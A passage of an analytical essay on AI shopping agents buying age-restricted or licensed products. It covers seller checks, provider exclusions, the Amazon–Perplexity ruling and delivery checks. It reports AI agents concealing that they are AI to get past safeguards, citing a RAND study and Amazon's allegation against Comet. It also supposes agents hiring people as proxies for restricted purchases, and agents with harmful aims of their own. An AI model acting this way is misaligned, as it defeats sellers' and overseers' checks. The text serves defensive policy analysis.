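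The guide presents recognition largely as a way to give customers their loyalty discounts and personalised prices. It advises shops to build a simpler checkout for agents, with guest purchases and no compulsory account. That is good advice for its example, a cotton T-shirt, but a seller of a licensed product needs customers to have accounts so that it can record proof of a licence or age and check later orders against it. Brannon's advice for wholesale alcohol is a better model: the seller should approve a company's account before accepting any order, then limit the account to authorised buyers and approved addresses.

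Shops may have to support several overlapping systems for a while. Brannon reports that FIDO, an industry group that sets standards for secure logins, began work on shared rules in 2026, with AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points. *Agentic AI Commerce* (Gatto, 2026) reports that NIST has launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support secure agents that can work with one another. Either body could define a common way to mark a product as restricted and to attach proof of age or a licence to an order. If neither does, shops will have to build their own systems, which probably only the careful ones will do.

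### What the seller still knows

Diversion controls rely on five facts: who the buyer is, whether they hold any licence the product requires, what they want it for, how much they have bought over time, and who will receive it. The table compares an order that an agent openly places for its user with one from a person an agent has hired.

| Fact | An agent orders for its user | A hired person orders in their own name |
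|---|---|---|
| Identity | The user's, if a card network or the shop has verified it | The hired person's, which is genuine |
| Licence | The user's, if the seller asks for it | The hired person's, if they have one |
| Purpose | Missing, apart from what the user or agent states | Missing, apart from what the hired person believes |
| Quantity over time | The user's earlier orders from this seller | The hired person's earlier orders from this seller |
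| Recipient | Whoever takes the parcel | The hired person; whoever gets the product next is missing |

A seller may know more about the real customer when an AI agent orders openly than when a hired person places the order. Most of the facts the seller has about an agent's order concern the person who gave it the task. If a hired person orders instead, the seller has facts only about that person and no sign that anyone else is involved.

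This limits what the card networks' schemes can achieve, because they improve only the first kind of order. If shops become good at questioning agents, a harmful plan may shift to hired people, whom shops question less. That would be displacement, but it would also add a person who might refuse or call the police.

A licence is the most useful of the five facts because a seller can demand it from both an agent's user and a hired person.

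A buyer's stated purpose is the weakest check, and it is weaker still when the buyer is an agent, because an agent can give a fluent, well-informed answer to almost any question. A good explanation from an agent is therefore hardly evidence of a legitimate purpose. A seller who is unsure should speak to the agent's user.

In both cases, the seller's information about quantity is incomplete because each seller sees only its own sales. A mandate does not fill this gap, since it authorises one order and does not record what the customer has bought elsewhere. A card network could in principle see purchases from many shops, but it would need to know what was in each basket, which many customers would reasonably find intrusive.

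### Products that agents may not buy

AI providers can avoid most of these problems by keeping restricted products out of their shopping services. OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, updated in September 2026, prohibit listings for alcohol, nicotine, prescription medicines, firearms, explosives and their precursors, and acutely hazardous chemicals. They also exclude weapons such as certain knives and crossbows where the law restricts them. According to Brannon, the checkout in Google's conversational search service, AI Mode, leaves out products that require an identity check.

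Excluding a whole category has the same advantage as a legal ban, because nobody has to judge the customer's intentions. It restricts lawful customers much less than a ban does, since an adult who wants wine can still order it from the shop directly. People who depend on an agent because they find websites hard to use would lose more, and they may eventually need a route with proper checks.

But OpenAI's policy applies to product listings and sellers within its own shopping services. It does not state whether a Dot may buy the same products from another company's website, where a Dot can also shop. OpenAI should clarify this, because a rule limited to its own listings would not cover much of what its agents can buy. No company's policy binds somebody who runs an openly available model on their own computer.

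The exclusions would also be more useful if they covered hiring. An agent that may not buy a product should not be free to pay a stranger to buy it without review. Some of these errands are legitimate, such as collecting a prescription for a user who is ill, so a complete ban would be too strict. The provider could ask the user to confirm the errand and could tell the hiring platform that it involves a restricted product.

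### When an agent refuses

Agents can also refuse individual purchases, and they may have better grounds for doing so than any shop because they may have the whole conversation that led to the order. If a user talks at length about wanting to hurt someone and then asks for a hazardous product, the agent has evidence of the purpose that a shop would lack if the user ordered from it directly.

This works only if the user tells the agent about the plan. A bare shopping request gives the agent no more information than a shop would get. The user can also still buy the product in person after a refusal, so the refusal's value depends on whether anyone follows it up.

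Relying on the agent to refuse also fails when the harmful aim comes from the agent itself. The check must then be something the agent does not control, such as a fixed list of excluded products in the payment system. AP2 follows the same principle by requiring ordinary software to control the approval screen. A wallet provider could extend this to products by blocking payments for restricted items, whatever the agent decides.

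False positives are a problem here too. People complain about their neighbours and also buy weedkiller, and the two are usually unrelated. An agent that refused too readily would annoy its users, who could switch to a less cautious one.

### Amazon's attempt to keep an agent out

A shop might prefer to keep other companies' agents off its website. Amazon tried this with Perplexity AI, whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Mondaq, Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get round technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems while the case continued.

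On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned that order. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law that applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The court held that Comet's assistant is a tool, not a person, so the question was whether Perplexity or the user had accessed Amazon's computers (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

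Comet runs on the user's own machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but never connect to Amazon's servers. The court concluded that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

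The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerns only a temporary order, and the case went back to the lower court.

The decision makes it harder to use hacking law against companies that build shopping agents, but it matters less for hazardous goods. Amazon can still set terms of service for its website. The ruling was about access to computers, so it did not cancel any duty to check a customer's age or licence, and a shop can still refuse an order that fails those checks. The ruling also may not cover every agent. According to Keverenge, each Dot runs on its own computer in the cloud, so a court could find that OpenAI's machines do connect to the shop.

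Detection may be a bigger problem than the law. A shop cannot apply a special rule to agents if it mistakes an agent for a person, as Amazon alleged had happened with Comet.

### Agents that conceal what they are

*Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, a RAND study by Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), found that several leading AI models got past safeguards in biological design software by misrepresenting or concealing their identity as AI. The study did not involve shops, so it does not show how often an agent would do this at a checkout. Shops also differ from this software because a buyer who claims to be human may still have to provide a card, an address and a licence.

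The finding is nevertheless a good reason not to rely on agents to identify themselves. The card networks' schemes help sellers recognise agents that cooperate, but an unsigned order could come from a person or from an agent that has not joined a scheme. It is safer to attach the check to the product. If a product requires a licence, the seller should demand the licence for every order, whether a person or software filled in the form.

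Pinsent Masons similarly advises British retailers that they remain responsible for preventing underage sales when an agent places the order. An agent could accidentally get past an age check designed only for people, so the firm recommends tying the check to the human customer's account or identity instead of the agent's session, and not accepting the agent's assurance that the customer is old enough.

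Regulators could test how well this works by having agents order ordinary age-restricted products from a sample of shops, for test customers who have no proof of age, and counting how many orders go through. The results should be reported separately for agents that identify themselves as AI and agents that don't, since a shop that is strict with agents it knows about might not notice the others.

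### Better records than a shop counter

Automated orders can leave investigators more detailed records than purchases in person. Under AP2, the signed mandates and receipts show what the user approved, what the shop agreed to sell and who took the payment, so none of the parties can easily deny its part later. The AI provider may also have the user's conversation with the agent. After a cash sale in a shop, investigators may have only a till receipt and some camera footage.

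These records should deter some malicious users. They could also clear a user whose agent acted without permission, because a closed mandate that breaks the limits in the open mandate is evidence that the user did not approve the order.

The AP2 specification does not settle how long anyone must keep the records or how investigators can obtain them. It says an automatic way to retrieve the checkout mandate would be very useful, but leaves the details out of this version. Lawmakers could set these rules for controlled products. The EU already requires sellers to keep details of professional customers' purchases of restricted explosives precursors for 18 months, and the same period would be a sensible minimum for an agent's order.

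If the agent hires somebody to make the purchase, the seller's records lead only to that person, so police would also need the hiring platform's messages and payment records.

### Checks at the door

Delivery is the last chance for a person to check the order. Alcohol sellers already depend on this check. Brannon reports that Louisiana requires an age check and a signature on delivery, and that companies must keep the records for two or three years, depending on who delivers. British law also requires online alcohol sellers to check the recipient's age on delivery, according to the same commentary.

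An agent cannot receive a parcel in person, so a human has to accept it. If the courier checks that person's name as well as their age, the seller learns whether the recipient is the customer. A mismatch is often innocent, such as a husband accepting his wife's parcel, but for a controlled product it is a good reason to return the order and ask the customer about it.

Britain's rules for online knife sales show how far such checks can go. In England and Wales, it is illegal to sell most knives to anyone under 18. Under the Offensive Weapons Act 2019, an online seller charged with this offence can defend itself only if it had an effective system for checking customers' ages and took reasonable precautions to have the parcel handed to an adult. The parcel must also carry a label saying that it must be handed to an adult, and the seller may not send it to a locker.

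Crime and policing legislation the government introduced in 2025 goes further. It requires online knife sellers to obtain a copy of the buyer's identity document and a photograph of the buyer before the sale. The courier must then check identification again and hand the parcel to the buyer personally. Sellers must also report bulk purchases to the police.

Where these stricter rules apply, they cover identity, quantity and recipient, which are three of the five facts. They would also make it hard for an agent to buy a knife without its user's knowledge, because the user would have to provide a photograph and then answer the door. A malicious adult could still do both, since the rules do not require a reason for the purchase.

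An adult hired by an agent could complete them too. The photograph, the document and the face at the door would all match, and the courier would have left before the adult passed the knife on. To catch that, the seller or the courier would have to ask whether the product is for somebody else.
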